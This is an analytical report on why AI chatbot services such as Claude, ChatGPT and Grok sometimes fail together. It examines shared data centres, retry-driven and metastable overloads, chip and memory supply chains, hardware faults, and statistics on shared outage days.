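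Claude and Grok would rarely fail this close together by chance. If Claude had five outages of this size over 90 days and Grok had ten, all at random times, the chance that any of Claude's would start within seven minutes of one of Grok's is about 0.5%. If all the outages fell in the busiest quarter of the week, it would be about 2%. These counts are assumptions, but the one for Claude is probably not far off, since Notebookcheck's figure of 99.4% availability for Claude's website means about 13 hours of downtime in 90 days. The start times come from the companies' status pages and could be off by several minutes, which would make a chance match somewhat more likely.

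The Claude and Grok failures could therefore have coincided by chance, but a shared fault in Memphis better explains the timing, the apology and Anthropic's wording. The evidence is weaker than for the November 2025 Cloudflare outage, for which Cloudflare published a full technical account. A common cause is likely but not established, because neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has confirmed that Claude lost machines in Memphis.

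### Displaced users and coincidence

When Claude and Grok stopped working, some of their users probably switched to ChatGPT, and a sudden rise in demand can overload a rival service. People on X suggested that this happened on 3 September. The timing is consistent with that explanation for ChatGPT, which failed 80 minutes after Claude.

Users switching between services cannot explain how the morning's outages began. Claude failed first, while the other two services were working, so it was not overloaded by users leaving them. Grok failed seven minutes later, which left very little time for enough Claude users to notice the errors, give up and switch. SpaceXAI also blamed its data centre.

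The main evidence against displaced demand as the cause of ChatGPT's errors is that OpenAI described a routing error, whereas a company that had run out of capacity would normally describe high load. Heavy traffic can expose routing faults, for example when a load balancer sends too many requests to one group of machines, so both explanations could be true. But OpenAI did not mention extra traffic, and there are no public figures on how many people switched to ChatGPT that morning. The second period of errors at OpenAI has no published cause.

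A shared Memphis fault is an even weaker explanation for ChatGPT's failure. OpenAI has contracts with many computing suppliers, but SpaceX is not known to be one of them. An indirect link is conceivable because OpenAI rents from Google, which rents from SpaceX, but nothing published suggests that any of OpenAI's work ran in Memphis through that arrangement. A power cut there at about 6:30 would also not obviously cause a routing error at 7:43.

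Coincidence is a fairly good explanation for ChatGPT's outage because OpenAI has so many incidents. Notebookcheck counted 36 on OpenAI's public list in July and 19 in August, or almost one a day. If incidents start at random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one begins during a period as long as Claude's outage. Most of the listed incidents were probably too small to make the news, so the chance of a noticeable one is lower. However, the outages came on Thursday 3 September during the American working morning, when software changes and heavy use probably make faults more common. Rigsby reports in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* that ChatGPT had already had an outage that Monday.

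Long faults at Anthropic are not rare either. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports one on 16 July that lasted 3 hours and 45 minutes, although most of the errors came in the first hour. A fault of that length does not require Grok and ChatGPT to fail at the same time.

The outages on 3 September probably had two unrelated causes: a physical fault that affected Grok and, most likely, Claude, and a routing error at OpenAI. Newman, who covered the outages for Wired, observed that simultaneous failures in one industry would usually point to a shared cloud company, CDN or other supplier. That is a sensible first guess, and it may have been right for two of the three services. An analyst who counts the day as one common-mode failure of three companies would overestimate how often all three fail together, while one who counts three separate faults would probably underestimate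 the risk of Claude and Grok failing together.

### Which buildings serve which models

A customer who wanted to avoid such a pair would have trouble finding out which buildings each model uses. Supplier lists include company names but usually not buildings, and a company such as AWS has many. Anthropic's lease became public because both sides chose to announce it, but it is unclear from the announcement whether Colossus 1 is used to run Claude for customers, train new models or both. The difference matters because an outage at a site used only for training would delay research without affecting users.

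Epoch AI's database lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, an unusually clear case because Anthropic rents the whole site. Colossus 2 has at least two users, and outsiders cannot see how they divide the machines or whether their sections have separate power and cooling. Tenants in the same building are less likely to fail together if they have separate equipment, but a supplier list would not show whether they do.

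In July 2026, *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center* (Hardiman, 2026) reported that Musk appeared to have acknowledged another site in Memphis, known as "Minihard". If Grok or Claude runs there, the simple division between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 is already out of date.

The power supply is just as hard to trace. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes a gas-fired plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that feeds one of the Memphis data centres. By July, state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Separate power plants could keep one site running when another loses its supply, but only if they do not depend on the same power lines. Outsiders would need a current map of the connections to judge this, but the utility's 2025 figures describe Colossus 1 before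 its second large connection was complete.

Customers therefore often learn about shared buildings only after a failure, if at all. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that businesses cannot judge the risk of a repeat when several providers fail without a clear cause. Dai recommended that they map their dependencies to include the infrastructure that AI companies rely on. That is good advice, but customers cannot include a building that neither the landlord nor the tenant will name. Whether landlords and tenants should have to name it is a question for disclosure rules.

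Even limited disclosure would help. Anthropic could say whether the requests that failed on 3 September were running in Memphis without publishing a floor plan or naming its other sites. Companies have reasons to keep exact locations private, including the risk of sabotage and negotiations with suppliers, but a business choosing a backup mostly needs to know whether its two providers share a site and roughly how much of each service depends on it.

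The number of shared sites may grow. SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity in operation in June 2026 and expected more than 2 GW by the end of the year, according to 凤凰网. In November, *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) put the company's target for 2027 at about 13 GW and considered it achievable, with 3.6 GW already under construction at several sites. The Information's reporting suggests a slower expansion, because the new managers want backup systems and testing in place before a site opens. More sites would give tenants such as Anthropic somewhere to move when a site fails, unless SpaceX fills them as completely as it filled Colossus 1.

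## Outages that spread through redirected users and retries

An outage at one AI service can cascade to another even if they share no building, cloud or CDN. When a chatbot fails, its users switch to a rival, and the extra requests can overload that service.

Suppose service A carries 60 units of load. Service B carries 30 and can handle 36. A fails and a third of its users move to B, which now faces 50 units, 39% more than it can handle. If B answers as many requests as it can and rejects the rest, 28% of requests to B fail, including some from people who have always used B.

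B had room for only 6 more units, or a tenth of A's users. If B had failed instead and a third of its users had moved to A, A would have gained 10 units, a sixth of its normal load. Small services are therefore at greater risk from a large rival's outage than large services are from a small rival's.

### Why rivals have little room

B would need a capacity of 50 units to absorb a third of A's users, and 40% of that capacity would normally sit idle. AI companies rarely have that many spare chips, as the Memphis case showed. Hicks and Collins add in *What Complex Failure Modes at Anthropic and X Reveal* that these companies cannot expand as quickly as an ordinary website when demand rises. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, told Runtime that manufacturers build GPUs into large custom assemblies, so engineers cannot add them one by one like ordinary servers.

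Hicks has noticed that Claude's problems often cluster when European and American traffic overlap. Rival chatbots are probably busy at the same times. If so, a chatbot is most likely to fail when its rivals have the least spare capacity for its users.

### How requests move

People can switch chatbots easily. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) analysed data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and found that users of the same app often use several models, although some models kept their customers despite higher prices. The data came disproportionately from programming and role-play apps, so other users may behave differently.

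During a ChatGPT outage in June 2025, searches for Claude nearly doubled and traffic to DeepSeek rose by 109%, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*. Some visitors may never have sent a prompt, but if requests rose as much as traffic, DeepSeek would have needed more than half its capacity free before the outage to handle them all.

Many businesses send their requests through a *gateway*, such as LiteLLM or Portkey, which tries another provider when the first one fails. A gateway can redirect thousands of requests within seconds, while a person may take several minutes to give up on a chatbot. If many businesses have chosen the same backup, it receives all their traffic at once.

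A redirected conversation can also put more load on the backup than an ordinary one. In *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), the backup model almost always lost track of the conversation when it received only the latest message, but kept track in 99.2% of 750 tests when it received the whole history. A useful switch therefore requires the backup to process a long prompt it has never seen.

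AI services normally save the results of processing the earlier part of a conversation so they can reuse them. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied recorded sessions of AI agents. The median prompt had 25,600 tokens, 98% of which had appeared in the previous request. Reusing saved results can cut the work of processing a prompt by a factor of up to 50. The backup has no saved results for a redirected conversation, so it must process the full prompt the first time. Service B's 20 extra units could therefore be an underestimate at first, though neither study measured this effect in a real outage.

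### Failed requests that come back

Software that receives an error usually tries again. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p and the software retries up to k times. It always makes the first attempt, makes a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The average number of attempts per request is:

1 + p + p² + … + p^k = (1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

If clients retry a failed request up to three times, a 10% failure rate raises the load by only 11%. A 50% failure rate multiplies the load by 1.875, and the multiplier approaches 4 as the failure rate approaches 100%. Retries therefore add the most load when the service is least able to handle it. The effect compounds if several layers of software retry. An app that retries three times through a gateway that also retries three times can turn one request into 16 attempts.

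The formula treats p as fixed, but in an overload, retries raise the failure rate, which causes more retries. Service B receives 50 units of new requests and can answer 36, so 28% of requests must fail on all four attempts. If p⁴ = 0.28, each attempt fails about 73% of the time, and B receives about 132 units of attempts. The retries do not help users as a group, because B still answers only 36 units.

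Retries are especially harmful when they arrive together. In a second paper, *Failure Atlas* (2026), Pandey and Singh ran 100 agents against a simulated provider that had a momentary fault. All the agents retried at the same fixed interval, so each wave exceeded the provider's rate limit, and 25% of requests failed permanently. In *ContinuityBench*, the same behaviour locked the agents out of their backup provider. Pandey and Singh work for a company that builds gateways, but the problem is well known in other kinds of software.

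Providers usually apply rate limits to each customer separately, so a burst of retries may cut one business off from its backup without affecting the provider's other customers.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

When A recovers and its users return to it, B's load falls back to 30 units, which it can handle. If rejecting requests takes B no computing time, it recovers immediately. But AI services can spend a lot of computing time on requests that fail. A user's software may give up after two minutes, when the model has already processed a long prompt, and then send it again. If every attempt times out like this, B's own 30 units become 120, more than three times its capacity. B can then stay overloaded even after A's users have left.

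*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) provides a general framework for such cases. A *metastable failure* is an overload that persists after its trigger is gone, because a feedback loop sustains it. It starts in a *vulnerable* system, which can handle its normal load but may not recover from a temporary overload.

Companies often run vulnerable systems on purpose because they are cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

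Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and AWS. At least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45% of the 22 failures, and sudden increases in load triggered about 35%. Retries sustained more than half of the 22. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one lasted more than three days.

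In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by reducing the load directly, for example by dropping requests. Google's engineers did something similar in June 2025 when they slowed the restarts that were overloading a database in Iowa. The sample probably overstates how long a typical metastable failure lasts, because companies seldom publish reports on minor incidents. Some reports also lacked detail, so the researchers had to use judgement to classify them.

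In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) reproduced metastable failures in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, on a single GPU. They sent requests at 60% of the system's capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, then returned it to 60% for twelve minutes. Without retries, service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. With up to three retries, none of the requests that arrived in those twelve minutes received an answer in time.

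Service did not recover within the twelve minutes even when Zhang and Wang stopped work on each request as soon as the user's software gave up. With this change, between 13% and 38% of the later requests succeeded, depending on the model. New attempts waited in the queue for almost their full two-minute limit, so the GPU typically started work on a retry less than half a second before the retry expired, then had to abandon it.

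The size of the surge affected recovery. After a surge to 150% of capacity, all three models that Zhang and Wang tested recovered despite the retries. That surge left about 54 seconds of unfinished work, well within the two-minute limit, while the larger one left about 182 seconds.

Service B's overload is mild by comparison, at 139% of capacity, but an outage at A could last for hours. If B queues every request, its backlog grows by about 23 seconds of work each minute. The backlog would pass a two-minute limit after about five minutes and a ten-minute limit after about 26. B can avoid this by rejecting requests early, though that turns users away.

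An AI service can also stay slow after a surge in traffic ends, even without retries. Lu and colleagues doubled the number of new agent sessions reaching a small system for ten minutes. Over the next hour, its useful output was 17 sessions an hour, compared with 138 without the surge. The extra sessions had filled the memory that holds saved results, so the system had to process long prompts again. This slowed every session, which kept more of them open and competing for the same memory.

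Before the surge, the system was using only a twelfth of its maximum prompt-processing speed, so an operator watching that figure would have expected plenty of spare capacity. It recovered on its own from a surge of 33%. In another run, the researchers ended all the sessions left over from a burst, and service returned to normal within two minutes. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) independently found the same kind of failure and reports that suspending work already in progress ends it more reliably than refusing new work.

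Both experiments used small systems and artificial surges, and large AI companies may have better protection. But if users arriving from a rival's service caused such a failure, it could continue long after they left.

### The outages of 4 June 2024

An early suspected case of users overloading rival services occurred on the morning of 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had trouble. ChatGPT had already been down overnight, and its second outage lasted from 10:14 a.m. to 1:07 p.m. New York time, according to OpenAI (2024). Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT went down twice in massive outage* reported that Claude's website then began to show errors and Perplexity's problems started around 11:40 a.m. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini.

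OpenAI traced ChatGPT's failure to its own systems. A service that manages database connections sent surges of traffic that made the database unavailable. Restarting the main server did not help. Engineers had to block all traffic to ChatGPT before they could switch to another database server, and then let users back in gradually. The outage resembles a metastable failure, though OpenAI did not call it one. Afterwards, the company made its software wait longer between attempts to reconnect.

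The fault was internal, so a shared supplier probably doesn't explain all three outages. OpenAI's API kept working, so businesses that used it had no reason to switch automatically to rivals. Any extra load on those rivals would have come mainly from people who could not use ChatGPT.

The evidence that redirected users caused an outage is strongest for Perplexity, which told users that it was receiving many questions and had reached capacity. Its trouble began almost an hour and a half after ChatGPT's second outage, leaving people plenty of time to switch. Tom's Guide also cited an estimate by the company QR Code Generator that searches for Gemini rose by 60%. The reporter thought extra demand was a more likely cause than the coordinated attack some people had suggested.

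The published evidence on Claude's outage is little more than the order of events, so an overload and an unrelated fault are both plausible. Israel Hayom's *Users report ChatGPT, Claude AI, Perplexity suffer major glitches* (2024) said the problems at Claude and Perplexity ended an hour later, but didn't give exact times. If they ended while ChatGPT was still down, either the two companies found a way to handle the extra users or demand was not the main cause.

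The companies' records could settle the question. If ChatGPT's users overloaded Claude, Anthropic's logs should show more people arriving soon after 10:14, especially new or infrequent users. An analyst would need to count people, not just requests, because retries increase the number of requests after any kind of failure. The rise should also come before the errors, since extra demand that arrived after them could have made the outage worse but not started it.

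The type of error also helps identify the cause. An overloaded service rejects requests because it lacks capacity or leaves them waiting until they time out, while a broken login system or a faulty update usually produces different errors. Recovery times are less useful, since a metastable failure at Claude could have continued after ChatGPT's users had returned to ChatGPT.

Neither Anthropic nor Perplexity appears to have published such records for 4 June 2024, and the companies involved on 3 September 2026 have not either. Spillover from ChatGPT probably caused Perplexity's trouble in 2024 and may have caused Claude's.

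## Shared chip supply and shared hardware faults

AI companies have little spare capacity to take on a rival's users, partly because they all wait for chips from the same few factories. An earthquake or a blockade could cut off the supply of new chips, which would slow every company's growth but leave installed machines running. A flaw in a widely used chip, or in the software that controls it, could disable machines already running at several companies.

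### From the lithography machine to the server

An *AI accelerator*, such as a GPU, begins as a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on the wafer with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and its *Our products* describes the technology as unique to ASML. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, makers of both advanced processors and memory are adopting these machines. Losing ASML would therefore slow production of both, but only gradually, because factories could keep using their existing machines for as long as they could maintain them.

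TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, makes most of the processors. Its market share depends on how the market is defined. Focus Taiwan (2026), citing the research company TrendForce, reported that TSMC had a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking in the second quarter. Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, expected 44% for the year in a broader market that includes companies making chips of their own design. The most relevant figure for AI is TSMC's share of production on the most advanced processes, which Epoch AI puts at about 90%.

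Intel and Samsung are long-term alternatives to TSMC, but they would be of little use in an emergency because moving an AI chip to another company's factory usually means redesigning it. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both companies reached the market with chips from their newest 2-nanometre processes before TSMC did, but those chips were processors for laptops and phones.

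An accelerator also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that hold the model's data close to the processor. Only three companies make it in large quantities. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to SamMobile (2026). The same three supply 87% of DRAM, the wider class of memory that includes HBM, based on figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

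TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process called CoWoS. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a report that Nvidia reserved more than half of the CoWoS capacity for 2026. Other manufacturers build the finished accelerators into servers, which also need network equipment, power supplies and ordinary memory.

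Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips provide much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names Broadcom as Google's long-standing design partner, while Amazon has had help from Marvell and Alchip.

Google and Amazon depend less on Nvidia because they design their own chips, but they rely on the same factories as Nvidia. TSMC makes Google's sixth-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 on its 5-nanometre process, and Google's seventh-generation TPU on its 3-nanometre process. All three chips use HBM and CoWoS.

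| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Do TPUs and Trainium depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Yes |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | About 90% | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% | Yes |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Nearly all | Yes |
| Chip design and drivers | Nvidia | Over 60% of AI computing capacity | No |

Memory and packaging are probably tighter limits than processors. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. If processors run short, these companies can outbid the makers of phones and PCs, but for HBM and CoWoS they mostly have to outbid each other. Wccftech has reported that Google plans to use Intel's packaging for its next TPU, possibly to get around this problem.

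### Six months without new chips

If deliveries of AI chips stopped everywhere for six months, companies would lose some capacity as old chips failed and miss the growth they had expected. The size of each loss would depend on the failure rate and on how fast demand grows.

Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs provides one estimate of how often GPUs fail. Over 54 days, GPU faults interrupted training 148 times and GPU memory faults 72 times, which Tom's Hardware calculated as an annual failure rate of about 9%. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta cluster, 78% of them from hardware-related causes. With eight GPUs in each server, that is a similar rate, about 8 hardware interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. Both figures probably overstate permanent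 losses, since some machines work again after a restart or repair.

For demand, the example uses the growth in the world's AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI estimates at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If a company starts with 100 units of capacity and uses all of it, its shortfall after t years is:

Shortfall = 100 × (3.3^t − 0.91^t)

| Months without deliveries | Capacity needed | Unmet growth | Lost to failures |
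|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 135 | 35 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 182 | 82 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 330 | 230 | 9.0 |

After six months the company has about 95 units and needs 182, so it can meet just over half of demand. About 95% of the shortfall is added capacity that never arrived.

This result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If demand grew by only 50% a year, the unmet growth after six months would be 22 units, still almost five times the losses from failures. The two would be equal only if demand grew by about 9% a year. The result also holds at a much higher failure rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2–5% a month. At 5% a month with no repairs, the company would lose 26 units in six months, about a third of the unmet growth in the original estimate.

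The example leaves out several ways to adapt. Engineers can make models need less computing power, and companies can delay training and use the freed chips to serve customers. The leading AI companies could also rent machines from others, since Epoch AI estimates that they do not use most of the world's AI computing capacity. They would probably outbid smaller companies, which would then face a larger shortage than the average.

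Such a shortage would mean tighter usage limits, higher prices and slower answers for users of every provider, but it would not cause simultaneous outages. It could make other outages worse by leaving fewer spare GPUs for failover.

Factory stoppages also take time to affect data centres. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If all of TSMC's factories stopped, accelerators already packaged could keep arriving for roughly two months. Deliveries would take the same time to resume after production restarted.

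### Earthquakes and shortages

On 3 April 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck off Taiwan's east coast. TSMC said that more than 70% of its factory equipment was working again within 10 hours and all of it by the end of the third day. None of its EUV machines were damaged. In the example above, three days without deliveries would leave a shortfall of about 1%.

A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 21 January 2025 was weaker than the 2024 earthquake but cost TSMC more. The company evacuated workers from some factories and later estimated its losses at about NT$5.3 billion (roughly US$160 million) after insurance, compared with about NT$3 billion in 2024. The losses were probably larger because the second earthquake was closer to Tainan, where TSMC makes many of its most advanced chips. TSMC said that its factories had resumed work without structural damage, but it did not give as precise a recovery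 time as it had in 2024.

After both earthquakes, TSMC had to discard some unfinished wafers. A wafer can spend months in a factory, so an earthquake can destroy weeks of work even if the machines restart within days. Neither earthquake is known to have interrupted an AI service. They are good evidence that TSMC can recover quickly from moderate damage, but not that it could recover quickly from a stronger earthquake that wrecked buildings or EUV machines.

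The shortages of 2026 arose instead because demand grew faster than factories could expand. In March, Zeng reported that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were at full capacity and that the company had raised wafer prices by more than 5%. In September, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) still described supply constraints on the advanced processes used for AI. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reported that the CoWoS shortage had spread to production equipment and packaging materials, and that Nvidia had reserved capacity earlier than competitors such as Google.

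TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and Zeng gives its latest target as 125,000. As packaging became less scarce, memory became the main limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three HBM makers as effectively sold out and projects that the shortage will last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

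The shortage also affects ordinary computers, because memory makers have moved production from conventional DRAM to HBM. Analysts cited by S&P Global (2026) expected SK Hynix's average price for conventional DRAM to rise by 265% in 2026. AI companies also need this memory for the servers that run their databases and networks.

TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in June that a synchronisation fault had delayed SK Hynix's mass production of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), until the third quarter. Samsung had already passed its customers' tests and started shipping. Between the first and second quarters, Samsung's share of the HBM market rose from 21% to 33%, while SK Hynix's fell from 58% to 50%. This shift suggests that customers can replace some of a missing supplier's output within months, though the delay may explain only part of it. Customers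 have no such alternative to TSMC's packaging or ASML's machines.

### Estimates for a blockade of Taiwan

A Chinese blockade could stop deliveries for much longer than any recent earthquake did. The best-known estimates measure a blockade's effect on the whole economy, not on AI services specifically.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | A blockade lasts a year and the world loses all of Taiwan's chips, but trade and financial markets suffer less than in a war | World output falls by about 5% in the first year |
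| Rhodium Group, December 2022 | A blockade stops all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world; sanctions and military responses are excluded | Well over $2 trillion of economic activity is at risk |

Rhodium Group, a research company, attributed up to $1.6 trillion of its figure to yearly revenue lost by companies that could not get Taiwanese chips. The figure predates most of the AI boom, so it probably understates what the loss of AI chips would cost now. Bloomberg Economics also modelled a war and estimated that it would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output.

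Both estimates depend on how complete the blockade is. A partial blockade that allowed air freight would probably do much less harm to the AI industry than to trade in heavier goods, because accelerators are small and valuable enough to ship by air. A complete one would stop deliveries immediately, since accelerators waiting in Taiwan could not leave. In the example above, a year without deliveries leaves the company with 91 units of capacity when it needs 330.

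TSMC's factories in other countries would give little protection against a blockade of Taiwan unless the remaining production steps could also happen elsewhere. The company began making processors for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in Arizona in 2025, but still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

### Faults in machines already running

There is no public record of a fault in an accelerator, its firmware or its driver stopping several AI services at once. (*Firmware* is software built into a device, and a *driver* is the program an operating system uses to control it.) Hardware faults are common, but they usually affect one machine at a time.

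Salpekar and colleagues counted 678 interruptions while training on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. HBM caused 23%, the largest share, and another 18% came from devices on PCIe, the connection that links GPUs and storage drives to the rest of a server. Some of the PCIe interruptions had a common cause, a firmware bug that switched solid-state drives into a mode in which they could not save data. Automatic checks found the affected servers and removed them, which was possible because the drives did not all fail at once.

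A training job usually stops when any one of its GPUs fails. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job with 100,000 GPUs would face a failure every 18 minutes and could take 10 minutes to recover, so it would do useful work only 44% of the time. A chatbot is much less fragile, because other copies of its model keep working when one fails.

A shared chip design can have a weak part that fails repeatedly. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 Nvidia GPUs over 855 days on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The most vulnerable component was the GPU System Processor, which takes over some of the driver's work from the server's main processor. More than 99% of its errors left the GPU unusable until engineers restarted the server. In one case, recovery took 23 hours.

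GPU errors caused none of Delta's eight system-wide outages in that time. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. This is fairly strong evidence that shared infrastructure is a greater danger to a whole site than its accelerators, although one university machine may not be typical. The weakest component also differs between sites. GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than other GPU hardware on Delta, but the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the leading cause of interruptions at Meta, where the chips were newer and probably more heavily used.

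A shared flaw can stop many machines together only if something triggers it in all of them at about the same time. One possible trigger is age. In 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that a firmware bug would make some of its solid-state drives fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. If a company installed such drives in a main server and its backup on the same day, the drives in both would fail on the same day. Two AI companies that started using the same batch of accelerators in the same month could in principle face a similar risk, though no such accelerator bug is publicly known.

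A new driver is another possible trigger, but data centre operators normally choose when to install one and can test it on a few machines first. Differences between chip models also limit the damage. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 GPU have a new bug* describes a fault that the cloud company CloudRift found in these two Nvidia cards. After a few days of use by virtual machines, the cards stopped responding until someone restarted the whole server. The H100 and B200, which large AI companies use much more, did not have the fault.

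Attackers could also trigger a shared flaw deliberately. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a vulnerability in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to a GPU. A customer renting part of a shared server could have used the flaw to take control of the whole machine, and Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments were exposed. Nvidia had released a fix two days before the disclosure. To stop several AI services at once, an attacker would have had to break into each cloud and time the attacks to coincide.

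Some faults produce wrong answers instead of an outage. *Silent data corruption* occurs when hardware miscalculates without reporting an error. According to *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Meta, Google and Alibaba have found it in working data centres. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a Meta analysis that found it in about one machine in 1,000.

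These errors are hard to trace. In the Meta training job, 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers came from seven servers, and finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had jumped to enormous values. The pattern points to individual defective machines, so the same kind of fault at Google and Meta is not evidence of a common cause unless both companies trace it to the same design error.

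A compiler, which translates a model's code into instructions for a chip, can spread a miscalculation more widely. In August 2025, a change to Claude's software triggered an existing bug in the compiler for Google's TPUs, which sometimes made Claude choose the wrong words. Anthropic reversed the change in early September. Automatic failover usually reacts to errors and delays, so it would not have switched customers to another provider while Claude kept answering.

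Using different chips protects against this type of fault but gives little protection against a supply shock. OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and so does Grok. Epoch AI attributes most of Google's computing capacity to Google's own TPUs, while Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium. A faulty Nvidia driver could therefore affect ChatGPT, Grok and part of Claude but leave most of Gemini unaffected. For a business that uses ChatGPT, Gemini would be a safer backup than Grok against that fault.

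## How often AI services fail together

A business choosing a backup for ChatGPT would benefit from knowing how often each candidate has failed at the same time as ChatGPT, but no public source appears to give that figure for 2025 or 2026. The best published count, in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025), covers earlier years. It uses what OpenAI, Anthropic and the role-play chatbot company Character.AI posted on their status pages up to 31 August 2024, and covers eight services.

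### Shared outage days up to August 2024

Chu and colleagues counted the days when two services both had outages. They saw no correlation between different companies' services and suggested that users could therefore keep one as a backup for another.

Their data allow a test of that reading. If two services fail independently, the expected number of days when both have an outage is the number of outage days for one multiplied by the fraction of days when the other has an outage. Claude had 29 outage days, and ChatGPT had an outage on 11.15% of all days, so independent failures would give about 3.2 shared days.

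| Pair of services | Shared outage days | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | 7 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT and Character.AI | 1 | 3.2 |
| Claude and Character.AI | 0 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's API and Anthropic's API | 1 | 1.8 |

ChatGPT and Claude had outages on the same day about twice as often as expected if their outages were independent. ChatGPT had an outage on 24% of Claude's outage days but on only 11% of all days. Chu and colleagues reported the 24% but did not compare it with the 11%.

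Twenty-nine days is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the 24% is wide, running from about 10% to 44%, and just includes 11%. Independent services would share seven or more days a little less than 4% of the time. That would normally be weak evidence of a link, but the most striking of several pairs will often have a low probability. The three chatbots form three pairs, which together shared 8 days, compared with 8.5 expected.

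The comparison also mixes different periods, because ChatGPT's record starts in February 2023, five months before Claude's. If all 63 of ChatGPT's outage days fell after Claude's record began, the expected overlap would be 4.4 days, and chance alone would produce an overlap of seven or more days about 13% of the time.

OpenAI and Anthropic also both had more incidents on working days, which raises the expected overlap. If every outage had fallen on a weekday, it would rise from 3.2 to 4.5 days. Combining both extreme assumptions gives 6.1 days, close to the seven observed. Growth may explain some of the rest. ChatGPT's outages tended to increase with its traffic, and the availability of Anthropic's services fell after April 2024, so outages were probably concentrated towards the end of both records.

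Joint failures caused by busy weekdays or growing traffic are real even when the services share no supplier, and only the mismatch in periods is a statistical artefact. Chu and colleagues' data are public as *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), so anyone could repeat the count for matching periods.

Two outages on the same day may also be hours apart. On days with an outage, ChatGPT was affected for an average of 82 minutes and Claude for 104. The outages would overlap on about one shared day in eight if both started at random times, and on about one in three if both started between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, when incidents peaked. The seven shared days therefore probably include only one or two on which the outages overlapped. One was probably 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT's users may have overloaded Claude.

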